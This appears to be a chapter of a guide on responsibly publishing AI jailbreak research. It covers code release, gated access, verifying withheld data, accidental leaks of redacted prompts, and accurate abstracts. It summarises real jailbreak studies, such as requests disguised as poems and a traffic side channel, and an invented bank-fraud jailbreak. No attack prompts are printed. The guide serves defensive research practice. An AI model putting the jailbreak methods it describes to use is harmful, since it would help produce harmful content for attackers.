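Researchers disagree most about whether to release code. *REPRO* (2026) released a program that searches for jailbreaks but withheld the jailbreaks it had found. *ChainAgent* (2026) kept its program private because it could make breaking into web applications easier. Withholding the program is more cautious, since a developer can block a list of known attacks but someone with the program can look for new ones. It also hinders defenders, who need such programs to test their own systems and already find no usable code for 36% of the papers in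 Lent and colleagues' survey.

The *REPRO* researchers did not notify the developers before submitting their paper. They offer the jailbreaks to any affected company that asks, but a company that hasn't heard about the paper won't know to ask.

Harmful outputs are seldom worth printing at length. The opening of an answer already shows that the model complied.

Plain harmful requests are usually safe to share, because an attacker already knows what they want to ask. Questions written by weapons experts are an exception, since they can reveal which facts matter. Another reason to keep some requests private is that developers could train their models to pass a public test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test with more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. The paper's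 own benchmark, which measures how much less safe models become under known jailbreaks, keeps its attacks private, partly to stop developers from training their models to pass it.

Altered weights are the hardest release to justify, because anyone who downloads a model retrained not to refuse no longer needs a jailbreak. Sharing an altered image generator may also be a crime in Britain. Developers can usually learn enough from a measurement of how easily the retraining worked, and a team that needs the altered model to develop a defence can ask for it privately.

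### Papers that made different choices

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested 25 models with harmful requests written as poems. They withheld the poems for safety and printed a harmless one about baking instead. They also published the attack's success rate for every model. The paper doesn't mention notifying the developers, though the researchers may have done so.

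Two months later, the same laboratory published a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers again withheld the prompts and outputs, and said the laboratory would decide on access requests case by case. But they also printed a template with the harmful part removed, and said the text was enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the setup. Some qualified professionals are attackers, so if the statement is true, withholding the prompts mainly stops people with less skill or patience.

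*Whisper Leak* (2025) studies a flaw that lets someone watching encrypted internet traffic guess what a person is discussing with a chatbot. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, they withheld the full results and source code until November so that the companies could prepare fixes. By then OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed countermeasures, while other providers had declined to act or hadn't replied.

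The researchers therefore published when only some companies had a fix in place for their customers. Publishing was reasonable after five months, because the remaining customers could at least learn of the risk. The fixes were also partial. In a test of one on a Microsoft-hosted model, the attack's accuracy score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, although the researchers judged that the attack was probably no longer a practical threat.

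*P2Patch* (2026), a study of repairs to ordinary software, decided separately for each piece of material whether to release it. It released most of its large collection of working exploits but withheld 30 for flaws that nobody had confirmed as fixed, and another 16 from test sets that also exercised an unfixed flaw. It will publish these when the affected project ships a fix or its maintainers agree that release is safe. It still gives readers the scores for every project, including those with withheld exploits.

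*CAROL* (2026) used a different rule, based on severity. It found 120 software defects and reported the 47 most serious only through private channels. Of the 73 that only crashed a program, it filed 42 publicly with working demonstrations and held back 31 at the vendors' request. No defect had a fix at the time of writing, so this rule depends heavily on grading severity correctly.

The *P2Patch* rule would suit a collection of jailbreaks better. A team could release each prompt once every affected developer had blocked it and a retest had confirmed the fix. The team should still withhold a prompt if small changes make it work again or if it could help someone build a weapon.

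### Who gets through the gate

Gated access means giving sensitive material only to vetted readers. In the *ADVERSA* study and the follow-up to the poems study, the researchers do the vetting themselves. They know the material best, but they also decide who may check their work, so they could turn away a critic.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a more independent system for vetting readers, used for a study of AI protein design rather than language models. The researchers found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening missed them. They delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted improved screening, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025. Readers who want the restricted data apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and give their identity, affiliation and intended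 use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each application, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms.

IBBIS sorts the material into several tiers by hazard and can declassify it as the risk falls. The researchers also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system and arranged for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. These precautions are useful because readers who have to email the author for material can lose access when the author changes jobs.

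Medical databases have restricted access in similar ways for longer. ImmPort, a repository of immunology data, requires identity checks, a review of the intended research and a signed agreement before anyone can download a controlled dataset. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants access for one year under its data agreement. Researchers must apply again for a new use, and collaborators at other institutions need their own approval. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* tells researchers to expect rules on storing and sharing the data, reporting incidents, and returning or destroying the files.

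Strictly limiting access to everything would waste effort. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural-science societies, made this complaint about draft NIH rules that treated all types of data identically, whatever the privacy risk. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* proposes seven tiers. Three would probably be enough for a jailbreak study: anyone could download the scores, researchers with a confirmed identity could get most prompts, and only a few specialists could see answers about weapons.

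Restricting material to vetted readers can fail because one of them shares it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy for anyone to download. The risk grows with the number of readers. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five readers and 40% with 50. The owner can use an agreement to punish a leak but can't reverse it. Letting readers inspect the most dangerous material on the owner's machine is safer than sending them a copy.

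Vetting can also approve people who would misuse the material and reject researchers who have good reason to see it. An identity check confirms an applicant's name but doesn't reveal what they intend to do. A rule that applicants need a university post would exclude the independent researchers who find many jailbreaks. The team should publish how many people applied, how many it approved and how long they waited, so that others can see whether applicants are getting access.

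### Checking evidence that readers can't see

When data stay closed, outsiders may never learn whether a result holds up. Upstream's *Does the NIH Intramural Research Program have a paywall problem* makes this point about a medical study based on records that only government scientists could use. In jailbreak research, even someone who has every prompt may get different results a month later, because companies change the models they host.

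When researchers withhold material, readers can lose the means to resolve discrepancies in a paper. In the introduction to their poems study, Bisconti and colleagues say that people checked 5% of the outputs, but in the methods section they say that people labelled 600 of about 60,000, which is 1%. They may have meant different sets of outputs, but readers can't find out from the published material.

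Readers also can't check how accurately the researchers scored the outputs. Bisconti and colleagues used three language models as judges, and acknowledge that such judges often label harmless answers as harmful. They still describe their success rates as probably a lower bound, because they scored conservatively. Maple and colleagues found the same bias in the judges for their benchmark. They reserve the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, who could determine how accurate the scores are.

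A journal or conference could arrange a similar check in four steps:

1. Before review, the authors put all the prompts, outputs and scores into one archive and fix its contents with a cryptographic commitment.
2. The reviewer, not the authors, picks outputs at random, including some that the authors scored as harmless.
3. The reviewer scores them without seeing the authors' scores, on a machine that the authors control.
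4. The paper reports how many outputs the reviewer checked and how often the scores disagreed.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) offers reviewers and affected companies a commitment of this kind for its restricted archive. Authors usually do this by computing and printing a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the archive. A reviewer who later receives the archive computes the hash again, and if the two match, nobody has changed the archive. Authors should add a long random key to the archive before computing the hash, or somebody could guess a short prompt and use the hash to confirm the guess.

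A matching hash doesn't prove that the records are complete or genuine. If a reviewer checks a random sample of 60 outputs that the authors scored as harmful and agrees with every score, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all the harmful scores are wrong. To find out whether the model produced the outputs, the reviewer needs to check the developer's logs or repeat some of the prompts with the developer's permission.

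### How withheld material gets out

Authors often leak a prompt while trying to illustrate it. A blurred screenshot may still be legible when enlarged, and the chatbot's sidebar may show a title that summarises the conversation. Cropped material can sometimes be recovered from the saved file, as researchers showed in 2023 with a screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. In 2019 Paul Manafort's lawyers filed a PDF court document with black boxes over some of the text, but anyone could copy the text from underneath. Retyping the harmless part of a conversation is safer than covering the rest.

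Copies of a withheld prompt are easy to overlook. The main text may omit a prompt that appears in an appendix, a slide or a table of failed attempts. Preprint servers may let readers download a paper's source files, which can contain passages the authors hid from the printed version. A prompt deleted from a public code repository's history may survive in other people's copies.

A description can reveal the attack even if every prompt stays private. One paragraph might give the kind of request, another the order of the steps, and a figure the layout, though each looks harmless by itself. The best test is to give the finished paper to a skilled colleague who has never seen the prompt and ask them to rebuild the attack on a model they have permission to test. If the colleague succeeds in an afternoon, publishing the paper would reveal the method. The authors can then cut the details that helped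 most and repeat the test with another colleague.

Researchers should run this test before submission, because many preprint servers keep every version of a paper, and posting a corrected one leaves the original available. If they do publish a dangerous detail, they should tell the affected developers immediately and ask the server to remove the old version.

### Warnings, titles and corrections

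Authors should warn readers what they will see and where, as in "Section 5 quotes racist threats". "This paper contains offensive content" doesn't help anyone decide which pages to skip. Reviewers need the same specific warning before they agree to review the paper. A warning doesn't prevent misuse, so adding one doesn't justify printing an output that the authors would otherwise withhold.

Titles need as much care, because many people will read nothing else. The title of the poems study calls the attack "universal". This is defensible if it means the attack works on many kinds of request, since the average success rate ranged from 37% to 53% across 12 categories of harm. But it would mislead readers who took it to mean every model, because the success rate on the poems the researchers wrote by hand ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

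The paper's figures for the size of the effect are also inconsistent. The abstract says that rewriting requests as poems raised success rates up to 18 times, the introduction says up to three times, and the results show an average increase of about five times. Only Qwen3 Max fits the figure of 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers to the poems than to the originals. For the follow-up, the abstract reports an average success rate of 71.3%, but a table caption attributes this figure to the ten best-performing prompts out of 40. If the caption is right, the abstract overstates the result.

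Claims often grow stronger in retelling. In *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, Landymore reports that Matteo Prandi, a co-author of the poems study, called the poems too dangerous to publish and also something "that almost everybody can do". If almost everybody can write them, withholding them protects few people. Prandi also said that another word would have been more accurate than "poetry", but that "poetry" was probably a better name. OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the test outputs as clear harms to communities and individuals, although the researchers produced them in an experiment. Schneier's headline, *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, names the wrong kind of attack. DW, in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025),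 was more careful and said that safeguards sometimes fail.

Authors can't control headlines, but they can state in a press release how many attempts they made, which models resisted and that nobody was attacked. They should also say who has fixed the flaw. In its announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft said it had worked with multiple vendors to reduce the risk, but a customer would also want to know which vendors had done nothing.

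Like the report to the developer, a paper should give each model's exact version, the settings and the test dates, because a company can change a classifier without renaming the model. If the researchers have tested a fix, they should report the results with and without it separately, as *Whisper Leak* does for the Microsoft-hosted model. *XOXO* (2025) words its claim about a repair well. After reporting a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant and testing it again, the researchers wrote only that they believed the company had fixed the specific attack in the paper.

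If a result proves wrong, the authors should post a dated correction at the top of the paper and say whether it changes the conclusion. They should send the correction to the developers, to any incident database that lists the finding and to journalists who covered it. They should also post a correction if a repair stops working, but only after telling the developer.

### A draft abstract, revised

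The invented jailbreak from the section on reporting made Company A's chatbot write messages impersonating a bank. Suppose all three harmful messages came from the same request. The company has now changed its safeguards, the embargo has ended, and the team has drafted an abstract:

> **Universal Collapse: Breaking the Safeguards of AI Chatbots.** We present a devastating attack that makes leading chatbots write fraudulent messages. (The next two sentences describe the method and quote the successful request.) The resulting messages are indistinguishable from a real bank's and could be used to rob millions of people. We print them in Appendix B and release our code.

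The team tested two chatbots, succeeded with one and never showed the messages to a potential victim. A reader could copy the method from the abstract without opening the paper. A revised version could read:

> **A Narrow Jailbreak for Fraudulent Messages in One Hosted Chatbot.** We tested whether two chatbots would write messages impersonating a bank, making 20 attempts at each of ten requests. From 12 to 14 May, Company A's chatbot (version of 4 May, standard mode) complied in 3 of 20 attempts at one request (95% interval: 5% to 36%) and in none of 180 attempts at the others. Company B's chatbot never complied in 200 attempts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.9%. We did not test whether the messages would deceive anyone. We reported the flaw to both companies and to Company C, whose chatbot we had not tested. Company A changed its safeguards on 20 July and then recorded no harmful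 messages in 600 attempts, 60 of them at the request that had worked. An outside reviewer checked all three harmful messages and 60 randomly chosen harmless answers, and agreed with our scores. We withhold the prompts, code and messages, but researchers can apply to the reviewer's institute for access to the prompts.

The revised abstract is longer, but a developer can learn more from it and an attacker less. It doesn't claim that the repair is complete. Sixty attempts without a harmful message would be extremely unlikely if the repair had done nothing and the request still worked 15% of the time, but the request could still work up to about 5% of the time.

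In October a member of the team finds that the request works again on a newer version. The team tells Company A the same day, waits for a second repair and adds a note above the abstract:

> **Correction, 19 October.** Company A's 2 October version wrote a fraudulent message in 4 of 20 attempts at the request described below. The company changed its safeguards again on 16 October. We have not yet tested the new safeguards.
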